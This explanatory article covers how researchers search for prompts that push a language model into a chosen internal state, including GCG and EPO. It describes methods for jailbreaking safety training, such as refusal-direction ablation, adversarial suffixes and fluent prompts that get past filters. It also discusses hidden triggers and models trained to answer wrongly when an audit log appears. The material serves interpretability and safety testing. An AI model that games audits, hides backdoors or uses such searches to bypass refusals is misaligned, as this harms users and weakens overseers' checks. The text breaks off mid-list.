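# Searching for Inputs That Put a Language Model into a Chosen Internal State

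## What does it mean to search for an input that produces a chosen internal state?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. To do this, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, which carry information about the text so far, such as what language it is in or whether it contains a dangerous request. Ordinarily, the model is given a text and computes activations from it. Researchers can also do the reverse by choosing a pattern of activations and searching for a text that produces it. People who study the inner workings of neural networks do this to learn what a given part of a model responds to, and people who work on AI safety do it to find out whether some unusual prompt could make a well-behaved model behave badly.

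### From text to activations

A tokenizer would split the prompt "The cat sat on the" into about five tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary and are often words or pieces of words. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector that represents the token at the first layer. In GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, this vector has 1,600 entries.

The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. The model then applies a stack of layers (26 of them in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google), and each layer adds two things to the stream. Attention brings in information from the current and earlier positions, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms what is already at the position. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*,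 write this for token $t_i$ at position $i$ and layer $l$ as

$$x_i^{(1)} = \text{Embed}(t_i), \qquad \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}),$$

leaving out some details such as normalisation. After the last layer the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. For the cat, much of the probability would presumably fall on words like "mat" and "floor". The program picks a token, appends it and starts again.

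Every layer adds to a running sum, so a change at layer 10 carries forward to all later layers. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the vector at the last position depends on the whole prompt. Most searches therefore read activations at or near the end. Chat models provide a convenient place to do this because their template puts a few fixed tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar (2026) reads activations at those tokens because they are the same for every request and come directly before the answer.

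### The problem stated formally

Write $h(x)$ for the activation that an input $x$ produces at a chosen layer and position, and $T$ for the target state. The search is then

$$\min_{x \in C} \; d(h(x), T),$$

where $d$ measures how far the activation is from the target and $C$ is the set of inputs that the searcher allows. $C$ might contain every string of 20 tokens that could follow a given question, or only the strings that read like normal English. The target can be a single point or a whole region, and a search can aim at several layers at once. Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, minimise a weighted sum $\sum_k \alpha_k d_k(e_k, E_k)$, in which $e_k$ is the activation at the $k$-th chosen layer and $E_k$ the region it should end up in.

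Computing $h(x)$ from $x$ takes one run of the model. Finding an $x$ that produces an arbitrary $T$ is much harder. With a vocabulary of, say, 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ different strings of 20 tokens, too many to try. Tokens are also discrete, so an optimiser can't change them by small amounts, as it can when it brightens a pixel by one per cent. The usual method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to propose token swaps and keeps the best one it has tested.

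A perfect match may not exist. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) note in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a model with a limited context window accepts only finitely many prompts, while activations range over a continuous space. A state is reachable if some real prompt produces it exactly in the unmodified model, and most points in the space are not reachable. A search may still find a prompt that produces a state close enough to the target to be useful.

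### Three means of control

Editing the activations directly gives the most freedom. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can halt the computation at a given layer, change the vector there and let the computation continue. Researchers call this steering. Its ordinary form is an addition,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is a steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, made such vectors from a single pair of prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted one set from the other. With the result added in, a model that had continued "I hate you because" with an insult wrote a declaration of love instead. A vector about weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, produced wedding talk in over 90% of completions,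 against about 2% without it.

A single pair also picks up accidents of wording, so researchers commonly average over many examples. If $D_+$ is a set of prompts with some property and $D_-$ a set without it, the difference-of-means vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{y \in D_-} h(y).$$

Akar obtains an "answer in German" vector this way, from German question-and-answer pairs and their English counterparts. Newer rules scale or rotate activations, but *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) still uses plain addition as its basic setting and focuses on which activations should be used to compute $v$.

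A soft prompt gives less freedom, because the experimenter leaves the layers unchanged and optimises only the vectors that enter the first one. The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) describes this as prompting directly in the model's embedding space. These vectors don't have to match any real token, so gradient descent can move them freely. In GPT-2-XL, twenty of them contain 32,000 adjustable numbers.

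A discrete prompt consists of real tokens, so a twenty-token prompt is twenty choices from the model's vocabulary. Discrete prompts are a very small subset of soft prompts. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) rank discrete prompts lowest in expressive power, optimised embeddings higher, and their own method, which also trains vectors inside the layers, highest. Performance on their text-generation tasks dropped significantly when they trained only the embeddings.

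An ordinary user types text, so they can only give the model a discrete prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) uses this limit as a safety measure. It builds on inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model on harmful examples under a prompt that asks for the harmful trait, so that the model shows the trait mainly when that prompt is present. Anyone can type that prompt, so Africa and Holmes replaced it with an invented token, trained an embedding for it, and deleted the embedding before deployment. The tokenizer only produces tokens from the ordinary vocabulary, so no typed text can produce the deleted embedding. They tested the method on a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice, using the English description of the trait as the prompt. The model gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when the training prompt had used an English label, and 0.1%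 of the time when it had used the invented token.

That protection was weaker against an attacker who had the model's weights. Africa and Holmes ran a gradient search over ordinary tokens, which brought the trait back nearly as much as the English label did on a Gemma model and about half as much on an OLMo model. It did not bring the trait back on Qwen. So even if nobody would find a state by describing it in words, a string that can be typed may still produce that state or one close to it.

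White-box access covers a model's weights and activations, while black-box access covers only its text inputs and outputs. Editing activations requires white-box access every time the model runs. An input search of the kind described here requires it only during the search, because the result is text that anyone with a chat window can type in.

### Refusal and the refusal direction

After a chat model's initial training on large amounts of text, developers train it further to follow instructions and to decline harmful ones. Training it to decline harmful instructions is called safety training, and the most visible result is refusal, as when a user asks for help with a crime and the model replies that it cannot assist.

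Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal in the activations of 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference of means at every layer and at every template token after the instruction. From these candidates they kept the vector that worked best on a separate validation set. This is the refusal direction, $r$, with unit-length version $\hat{r}$. They then intervened in both senses. Adding $r$ to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests; Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous. Removing the component along $\hat{r}$ from every activation,

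$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x,$$

made them answer harmful requests that they had refused before.

Because the experiment changes the direction and then observes the behaviour, it is evidence of causation, not only correlation. It does not show that refusal depends on this direction alone. Arditi and colleagues also edited the weights to remove the direction permanently, then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with under attack, as scored here by a classifier. For Llama-2 7B, the rate was 79.9% with no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and 22.6% with the default one. For the Qwen models, the system prompt made little difference.

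These results bear on adversarial robustness, which is the degree to which a model keeps to its trained behaviour when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. This is a harder standard than behaving well on average. A model that refuses 999 out of 1,000 harmful requests in ordinary use still has poor robustness if an attacker can reliably find wording the model won't refuse. An attacker with black-box access can only submit discrete prompts, so a successful edit of the activations is at most indirect evidence about robustness in that setting.

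### What can serve as a target

The most demanding target is a complete vector. Akar runs the model on a plain question, adds the steering vector at the template tokens, records the activations at four layers, and then looks for a suffix, a string placed after the question, that reproduces them. With $t_{\ell,p}$ for the recorded activation at layer $\ell$ and position $p$, and $a_{\ell,p}$ for the one that question $q$ and suffix $s$ produce together, the quantity to minimise is

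$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{p} \lVert a_{\ell,p}(q \,\Vert\, s) - t_{\ell,p} \rVert_2^2.$$

Every coordinate counts here, including the many that may have nothing to do with German.

A position along a direction is a much looser target, because it fixes only one number, the projection $\langle h(x), \hat{v} \rangle$ of the activation onto a unit vector $\hat{v}$, and leaves the rest of the vector free. When Winninger and colleagues targeted the refusal direction, they added a second term to hold the rest of the vector in place and found that it contributed little.

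The target can also be one side of a decision boundary. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. It computes $p(h) = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$ and assigns the activation to a class depending on whether the result is above or below one half. Winninger and colleagues trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless rewrites of the same sentences, and reached over 95% accuracy as early as the third layer. The search then only has to move the activation across the boundary. Attacks on image classifiers have long worked in the same way, by changing a picture slightly until it crosses a decision boundary. In Winninger and colleagues' probes, $w$ pointed in much the same direction as the refusal direction and $b$ was close to zero, so this target nearly coincided with the one defined by the refusal direction. However, a boundary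 is a loose target because there are infinitely many points on its far side, most of them unlike anything in the probe's training data.

Another family of targets comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A model seems to represent many more features than its vectors have dimensions, so single entries tend to mix unrelated things. An SAE is a second network that re-describes an activation $h$ as a long list of numbers, most of them zero:

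$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training makes $\hat{h}$ resemble $h$ while keeping $z$ sparse. Each entry $z_i$ is a latent, and ideally it corresponds to one recognisable concept. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) describe the task as finding the input that makes a chosen $z_i$ as large as possible, with no fixed target value. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) distinguish latents that respond sharply to one token from those whose activation spreads over a paragraph, such as a latent that detects French.

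The target can be an attention pattern instead of a residual-stream vector. An attention pattern is the set of weights with which one attention head, a sub-unit of a layer, draws on earlier tokens. Winninger and colleagues compared suffixes that got a model to comply with suffixes that did not. Certain heads put most of their weight on the harmful words of the request when the suffix failed, and on the suffix itself when it succeeded. One can then search for a suffix that produces the pattern seen in the successful cases.

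### Why people search

The oldest motive comes from work on image models, where researchers generate a picture that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible to see what the neuron detects. They call this feature visualisation or "dreaming". Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) applied it to text in *Fluent dreaming for language models*. They say dreaming differs from adversarial attacks mainly in its target, which is the model's internals rather than its output.

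An alternative is to run the model over a large body of text and collect the passages with the highest activation. This is efficient for thousands of features at once, because one scan covers them all, but it can only find what the text contains. Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to phrases like "for example" and "i.e." By searching for inputs, they found that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and more strongly when several such phrases appear together. Cardoso and colleagues add that scanning makes it hard to separate features that happen to occur together in a corpus, such as a topic and the language people discuss it in.

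A newer reason to search for such inputs is to find bad behavior before a model is deployed. In *Eliciting Bad Contexts*, Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025) imagine a model that behaves well in one context but would lie or insert a backdoor into code in a related one. They reduce the problem to "find a string that when run through the same model produces a bad result". They expect the search to need white-box access, although checking a result only requires looking at the output. At the time of writing, they knew of no approach that worked.

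A commenter on Irving, Bloom and Korbak's post objected that enough optimisation can make any language model output nearly anything, citing results in which controlling one embedding vector was enough to dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time. If so, every model has bad contexts, and finding one proves nothing about the model's intentions. Irving, Bloom and Korbak had already raised a version of this worry, but thought that bad contexts could still be sensibly distinguished from jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat safety training), though the distinction is subtle to define. Much of the difficulty lies in defining the constraint $C$. Graham and colleagues require fluent text, arguing that fluent inputs are more likely to occur in real use. They test whether search methods can recover known triggers, for instance in a model trained to answer science questions wrongly whenever the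 prompt contains a log showing that the model is being audited.

People who test safety training, by contrast, search for these inputs to find jailbreaks. If the refusal direction governs refusal, an input that moves the activation along it should make the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The direction also gives the search a more specific target than a desired opening for the reply.

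### Reaching the state and changing the behaviour

All of this assumes that an input that produces the target activations will also produce the intended behaviour. Researchers can tell how close a search came to its target by measuring the distance between the activations, but a person or an automated grader has to judge the model's output to tell whether the behaviour followed. A search can come close to a state that turns out not to control the behaviour, or it can produce the behaviour in some other way while the activations stay far from the target.

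Akar's German experiment is a harmless example in which distance to the target state did not track how often the model produced the intended behaviour. He first checked the target by adding the steering vector directly at the template tokens of Gemma-2-2B, which produced German answers to 27 of 30 English questions. He then optimised one suffix to work for many questions at once, and it produced German answers to 22 of 30 new ones. In another run, he had a larger model rewrite the half-finished suffix as readable text before the search resumed, and the resulting suffix produced German answers to 29 of 30. The final distance to the target was not significantly different between the two runs, so distance alone would not have revealed the gap in German answers. The exact size of that gap means little with 30 questions and a single random seed.

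*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts whose activations are closer to those of the original training context tend to bring back a suppressed behaviour more strongly. This similarity predicts the behaviour better than similarity of wording or meaning does. The result covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models and is a correlation, so it does not show whether the activations cause the behaviour.

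## How does a gradient search find such an input?

The simplest kind of search sets aside the requirement that the input be text, and optimises a soft prompt. Suppose the prompt has $m$ free slots that hold the vectors $p_1, \dots, p_m$, and let $L = d(h(x), T)$ be the distance between the activation and the target state. The searcher runs the model forward to compute $L$ and then applies backpropagation, the chain-rule procedure that also trains neural networks, from the targeted layer back down to the input. The result is a gradient for each slot, which gives the rate at which $L$ would change if each number in $p_i$ rose slightly. Every vector then takes a small step in the opposite direction,

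$$p_i \leftarrow p_i - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The loop repeats until $L$ stops falling.

Akar trains soft suffixes this way with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number. He uses them to estimate how close any suffix could come to the target. Every discrete suffix is also a possible soft one, so the best discrete suffix can't come closer to the target than the best soft suffix of the same length. The result is only an estimate because gradient descent may stop before it finds the best soft suffix.

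### Why the nearest tokens usually fail

A user can't type a soft prompt. Replacing each optimised vector with the nearest token embedding produces text that can be typed, but usually loses much of the effect. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Bäuerle and Wexler on BERT, an older Google language model, in which the feature's activation could drop to low values after the replacement.

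Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how little the nearest tokens may have to do with what a soft prompt does. They used GPT-2 Large and five text-classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. For each task they trained soft prompts to minimise

$$\ell(p) + \gamma \, \frac{\lVert p - E(w) \rVert_2^2}{n},$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the loss on the task and $E(w)$ contains the embeddings of an arbitrary text $w$ of $n$ tokens. The second term pulls the soft prompt towards $w$, with a weight $\gamma$ of 0.01. The 62 texts included instructions for unrelated tasks and random sentences from a large corpus.

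On four of the five tasks, the nearest tokens overlapped with the arbitrary text by at least 94% on average, and accuracy fell by about 2% or less compared with unconstrained soft prompts. With one soft prompt, the model sorted news stories by topic with 89% accuracy, even though the prompt's nearest tokens spelled out an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Soft prompts pulled towards a correct description of the task did no better than those pulled towards irrelevant text.

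Part of the explanation is geometric. A vocabulary has finitely many embeddings, and every vector in the space is nearest to one of them, so each token has a whole region of vectors that round to it. Two vectors in the same region can have very different effects because all the later layers compute with their exact values. Rounding discards a vector's position within the region, which may contain much of what the optimiser found. The mismatch was easier to produce in larger models. Forcing a soft prompt to round to arbitrary text lowered accuracy by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% in the largest.

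Khashabi and colleagues built these prompts deliberately, so their main experiment shows that a working soft prompt can round to useless text but doesn't measure how often an ordinary one does. But they observed that soft prompts trained without the extra term also round to seemingly irrelevant text.

### Earlier searches over real tokens

Researchers had several ways of dealing with this before GCG:

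- Gumbel-softmax methods replace the hard choice of a token with a randomly perturbed mixture of tokens, so that gradients can pass through it. Thompson and colleagues report that this failed on BERT and had moderate success on smaller models.
- AutoPrompt (2020) picks one slot at each step, uses the gradient to propose tokens for it, and tests them.
- Hard Prompts Made Easy (2023), also called PEZ, rounds a soft prompt to real tokens at every step, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the unrounded vectors.
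- ARCA (2023) averages gradients over several neighbouring prompts to estimate the effect of a swap more accurately.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient, step by step

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, presented GCG as a simple extension of AutoPrompt. They wanted suffixes that would make chat models comply with requests they normally refuse. Ideally, a search would test every possible single-token swap and make the best one. With 20 slots and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that would take about 640,000 runs of the model for a single step. GCG uses the gradient to decide which swaps are worth testing. One step goes like this:

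1. Run the model on the current prompt, compute the loss, and backpropagate it to every slot that the search may change.
2. For each slot, estimate how the loss would change with every token in the vocabulary, and shortlist the $k$ tokens with the largest predicted drop. Zou and colleagues set $k$ to 256.
3. Build a batch of candidates, 512 in their experiments. Each is a copy of the current prompt with one randomly chosen slot changed to a random token from that slot's shortlist.
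4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its actual loss.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss as the new prompt.

The estimate in step 2 is a linear approximation. If $g$ is the gradient at a slot, $e$ the embedding of the current token and $e_v$ the embedding of a possible replacement $v$, then

$$\text{predicted change} = g \cdot (e_v - e).$$

Papers usually describe this as a gradient with respect to a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at the current token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The gradient's entry for token $v$ is $g \cdot e_v$. This differs from the predicted change only by $g \cdot e$, which is the same for every replacement, so both rank the tokens in the same order.

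Suppose embeddings have only two entries, the gradient at some slot is $g = (0.5, -0.2)$, and the current embedding is $e = (1, 0)$. Candidate A has embedding $(0, 1)$, so the move from the current token is $(-1, 1)$ and the predicted change is $-0.5 - 0.2 = -0.7$. Candidate B has embedding $(-1, 0)$, so the move is $(-2, 0)$ and the predicted change is $-1.0$. Both predictions are good enough for the shortlist, so the search tests both candidates.

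| Candidate | Embedding | Predicted change in loss | Change found by running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| B | (−1, 0) | −1.0 | +0.1 |

The search keeps A, although the gradient favoured B. The values in the last column are invented to show why the linear estimate is used only to filter candidates. The gradient describes the loss near the current embedding, but a swap can move to a token far from it. B is further from the current embedding than A is, so its linear estimate can be further off.

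Cardoso and colleagues measured how noisy the filter is when the target is an SAE latent. For 50 latents in Gemma-2-2B, they took prompts from the intermediate steps of earlier GCG runs and generated new swaps, half from a gradient shortlist of 1,024 tokens and half from the model's own predictions of likely text. Within the shortlist, tokens with the best gradient scores improved the activation only slightly more often than tokens with worse scores, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement because a few of them improved it a lot. Among the swaps drawn from the model's predictions, many that helped had poor gradient scores. The helpful tokens that the gradient ranked lowest were mostly punctuation and formatting. The gradient is therefore informative, but a search that relied on it without step 4 would often make the wrong swap.

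Step 4 also uses most of the compute. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 candidate evaluations for one suffix. Each step still tested at most a tenth of the 5,120 shortlisted swaps. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) applies GCG to a different problem, recovering an unknown input from a model's outputs, where a run takes about 490,700 forward passes.

GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in step 3. AutoPrompt chooses one slot in advance and tests replacements only there, while a GCG batch covers all the slots. With the same number of candidates per step, this change made a large difference. GCG got Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, to output the exact target string for 88% of 100 strings, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat the figures were 57% and 3%. PEZ and a Gumbel-softmax method called GBDA produced no exact match on either model. The gap was much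 smaller on an easier task, where any attempt by Vicuna to comply with a harmful request counted as success. GCG reached 99% on that task and AutoPrompt 95%.

The same search can find one suffix that works on many requests. Zou and colleagues limited the gradient for each training request to unit length, so that no single request dominated, and then added up the losses and gradients. They started with one request and added another whenever the current suffix worked on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with the full set. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a suffix trained on 25 requests succeeded on 84% of 100 new ones.

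### From a target sentence to a target state

In its original form, GCG minimises the negative log-probability of a chosen opening for the reply. If the opening consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_H$, the loss is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

Zou and colleagues chose an affirmative opening because they expected that if a prompt put the model into a "state" in which agreeing was the most likely way to begin, the rest of the answer would probably follow. The target sentence is then an indirect way to reach an internal state that nobody has specified. A search with an internal target specifies the state and replaces the loss with $d(h(x), T)$.

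The five steps stay the same, since they only require a loss that the searcher can compute and differentiate. But as Winninger and colleagues note, the forward pass can stop at the last targeted layer, because nothing after it affects the loss. Backpropagation starts there too, and the input no longer has to include the target sentence. The earlier the target layer, the more computation this saves. If all layers take about the same computation, a search that reads only layer 5 of a 16-layer model needs roughly a third of the layer computation. Akar's deepest target in Gemma-2-2B is layer 22 of 26, so stopping there would save only the last four layers.

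When the target is internal, the search must read the activation at or after the first position it can change, because swapping a token has no effect on earlier positions.

Akar compared the two kinds of loss. Both searches used the same 30 English questions, the same starting suffix and 250 steps, and optimised a separate suffix for each question. One used the ordinary GCG loss, with a German sentence announcing an answer in German as its target. The other used his own loss, the squared distance to the steered activations. Gemma-2-2B answered 36.7% of the questions in German with the sentence target and 86.7% with the activation target. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 83.3% and 96.7%. He tried only one target sentence and notes that others might have done better, so the comparison doesn't establish how large the advantage is in general.

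The choice of distance also mattered. Akar tested a loss from Winninger and colleagues' code, which sets a desired angle between the activation and the steering vector and leaves the rest of the activation free. On Gemma-2-2B, it reached 53.3% when it used the same template tokens as his own loss, and 40.0% when it used only the last token of the prompt. His own loss, which sets a stricter target, gave better results on this task.

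*The Safety Operator* (2026) uses an internal loss for defense. Its search tunes a suffix that follows a fixed safety instruction. It computes a loss over several layers on batches of harmful and harmless queries, and ranks token swaps by the gradient of that loss. In the last step, it accepts the best candidate only if that candidate has a lower loss than the current suffix, whereas Zou and colleagues' original GCG always moves to the best candidate in the batch, even if it is worse than the current prompt.

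### Local minima

For this kind of search, a prompt is a local minimum if no single token swap lowers the loss. Better prompts may exist, but the search would have to change two or more tokens at once to reach them. A search that follows *The Safety Operator*'s rule stays at such a prompt once it arrives, while one that follows the original rule can leave but may later return.

Thompson and colleagues describe a common case in which an important word consists of two tokens. Replacing half of another word with half of the right one usually produces nonsense, so neither swap looks useful alone, although making both would help. Testing all pairs of swaps is impractical because, with 20 slots and 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 single swaps but nearly 200 billion ways to change two slots.

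The effect causes large differences between runs. Thompson and colleagues tested EPO, their extension of GCG that also rewards fluent text, on the Pythia-12B neuron that responds to phrases like "for example". They ran it 60 times from random starting prompts, and the highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Below an activation of about 5, the neuron also reacts to many unrelated prompts, so someone who had made only one of the weaker runs might have concluded that it responds to something else.

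Cardoso and colleagues separated the effect of the starting prompt from that of the random choices during the search. For each of 50 latents, most of them difficult, they ran GCG three times from a prompt the model had written and three times from a string of random tokens. The model-written start led to the higher activation in 62% of cases. But runs from the same start still varied widely. The median gap between the best and worst was 20% of the highest activation found in a large text corpus, so several independent runs are necessary even with a good starting prompt.

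A flat loss curve is hard to interpret for the same reason. When Akar tracked the search for a single German suffix across 20 questions, the loss fell quickly and changed little after about step 100 of 250. The search may have been stuck, or there may be no 20-token suffix that comes much closer to the target.

### Triggers that give no signal until they are complete

Local minima at least leave the search with differences in loss to follow. A hidden trigger made of several tokens may not. Suppose that a developer has trained a model to behave normally unless two particular tokens appear side by side, and write the loss as

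$$L(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if both tokens are present in order,} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A prompt that contains one of the two tokens has the same loss as a prompt that contains neither, so the search is no more likely to keep a correct token than a wrong one. For two given slots and a vocabulary of 32,000, a random guess gets both tokens right about once in a billion tries. A real network is smoother than this formula, and swaps will change the loss a little for unrelated reasons, but those changes don't lead towards the trigger.

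Graham and colleagues tested this with models they had trained to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared. The searches tried to make the wrong answers more likely. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%, and neither recovered a password of two or three tokens. The difference between the two rates means little, since each method generated only about 50 prompts. Both methods usually failed to find even a one-token password, which suggests that the gradient rarely put the right token on the shortlist, or that the random draw then missed it.

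A better target can restore the signal. Graham and colleagues also ran EPO on their model with the audit-log trigger, but it failed to recover the trigger from the answers alone. They then trained a linear probe to detect the trigger in the model's activations and used the probe's direction as the target. The resulting prompts came much closer to the trigger and produced the wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. An activation can move part of the way towards a target before the output changes, which gives the search something to follow. However, training the probe required examples of the trigger, which someone looking for an unknown trigger wouldn't have.

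### Improvements from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods keep GCG's basic loop but change how it starts, how it proposes swaps or how it explores. Cardoso and colleagues' ADAPT changes all three. It begins with a beam search, which grows prompts from single tokens by adding likely next tokens and keeps the best few at each length. If the search measures the activation at the last position and adds tokens only at the end, that position moves with every addition. For a latent that responds to a single word, this could produce a prompt that just repeats the word, so ADAPT also inserts tokens in the middle.

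After the beam search, ADAPT improves the prompts by swapping tokens. Half the swaps are guided by gradients, as in GCG, and half insert tokens to which the model assigns high probability. ADAPT divides the prompts into three groups and always keeps the best ones in each, so that variants of one early success can't displace all the other prompts.

ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of 486 latents in Gemma-2-2B, and a higher activation than a beam search without gradients on 84.0%. GCG had done better than the plain beam search in early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, which helps explain why a combination of the two performed more evenly. Each search took about 80 seconds, and GCG had 32 candidates per step instead of the 512 that Zou and colleagues used. The comparison supports using ADAPT to study many latents with limited compute, but it does not show whether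 ADAPT would keep its lead in a long search for a single prompt.

Other changes allow larger jumps. Winninger and colleagues' version of GCG can replace several tokens in one candidate, and Akar has a larger model rewrite the entire suffix at once, halfway through the search. Akar suspects that the rewrite helps by restarting the search in a new place, but he did not test this separately.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) instead reduces the computation needed for the gradient by replacing backpropagation with a separately trained predictor. The predictor estimates the gradient from an activation that the search already computes in a forward pass. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, because the search still picks the final swap by its true loss. The search still has to run forward passes for the candidates and can change only one token at a time.

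## How can the search be kept to readable text?

GCG usually returns gibberish, which Cardoso and colleagues describe as a mixture of languages, scripts, punctuation and word fragments. Its loss depends only on the target and doesn't reward fluency. Fluent text makes up a very small part of all possible prompts, so the search rarely finds it.

Graham and colleagues expect fluent inputs to be more likely in real use, to reveal more about the mechanism behind a behaviour, and to represent patterns that carry over to similar prompts. Attackers also want readable text because developers can filter out improbable strings before they reach the model, and a fluent prompt is more likely to get past such a filter.

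A search can edit tokens freely but penalize unnatural text. Alternatively, it can have a language model write the candidates and use the target only to choose among or reweight them.

### Cross-entropy as a measure of fluency

A search may test tens of thousands of candidates, far too many for people to read, so it needs an automatic measure. The usual one is the prompt's average cross-entropy under a language model,

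$$\text{CE}(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

which is low when the model can predict each token from the ones before it. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is $e^{\text{CE}}$. If every token in a prompt had a probability of 1/40, its perplexity would be 40 and its cross-entropy about 3.7.

Thompson and colleagues found the same average, with a standard deviation of 1.1, for 12-token passages from the Pile, Pythia's training text. They treat prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 (a perplexity below about 400) as within the normal range. These values are higher than those for long documents because a short passage gives the model little context for predicting the next token.

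Graham and colleagues asked people to rate the fluency of a subset of their examples, and the ratings agreed closely with cross-entropy (correlation 0.94). However, optimising cross-entropy will steer a search towards text where the two disagree. The easiest such text to find is repetition, since a model assigns a high probability to a word that has just appeared several times. Graham and colleagues therefore only count outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. They add that the measure favours generic sentences and depends on which model computes it.

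Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose *FLRT* method searches for fluent jailbreaks, found a prompt that made no sense to a human reader even though its perplexity under Llama-2-7B was only 17.6. They therefore averaged the cross-entropy over several models, because a nonsensical string is much less likely to have a low cross-entropy under two or three models than under one. They also added a repeated-token penalty that grows faster than the number of repeats. This penalty is too harsh on words like "the", which ordinary prose repeats often.

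### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) adds a fluency term to GCG. Thompson and colleagues look for the prompt $t$ that maximises

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda \, \text{CE}(t),$$

where $f(t)$ is the activation of the chosen feature and $\lambda$ is the fluency weight. With $\lambda = 0$ only the activation counts, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the search give up more activation for more natural text.

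The sign of the fluency term is easy to get wrong. Thompson and colleagues subtract the cross-entropy from a quantity that they maximise, so likely text scores better. Graham and colleagues print the EPO objective as

$$-f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i.$$

To raise the activation, a search would have to minimise this expression, but that would also lower the log-probabilities and so favour unlikely text. A minus sign before the second term would make the expression agree with the original. The missing sign is probably a misprint, because Graham and colleagues write that a higher $\lambda$ gives more fluent output. Thompson and Sklar's formula for the fluency term also lacks the minus sign.

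The best value of $\lambda$ varies a lot between features, and nobody knows it in advance, so EPO searches with several values at once. In one experiment, Thompson and colleagues looked for prompts that make Pythia-12B predict the token "dog". They defined $f$ as the model's score for "dog" minus its score for the strongest alternative. The search rejected any prompt that contained the letters "dog", because otherwise it often just repeated the word. The table shows how the choice of $\lambda$ changes the result, using three of the seven prompts they list and $L_\lambda$ calculated for three values of $\lambda$.

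| Prompt | $f$ | Perplexity | $L_{0.1}$ | $L_{1}$ | $L_{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 0.97 | 91 | 0.52 | −3.54 | −44.1 |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 208 | 2.71 | −2.10 | −50.1 |
| A string that mixes "canine" with fragments of code | 4.57 | 6,718 | 3.69 | −4.24 | −83.6 |

The near-gibberish string scores best at the lowest fluency weight, and the most readable prompt scores best at the highest. All three prompts lie on the Pareto frontier, which consists of the prompts that no other prompt beats on both activation and fluency. EPO returns the whole frontier, so the user can decide afterwards how much fluency to give up for more activation.

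To trace this frontier, EPO keeps a population of prompts, one for each weight. Thompson and colleagues used eight weights between 0.1 and 10, spaced by equal ratios, and prompts of 12 tokens. One step goes like this:

1. For each of the eight prompts, compute the gradient of the full objective, including the fluency term, and shortlist 512 tokens for every slot.
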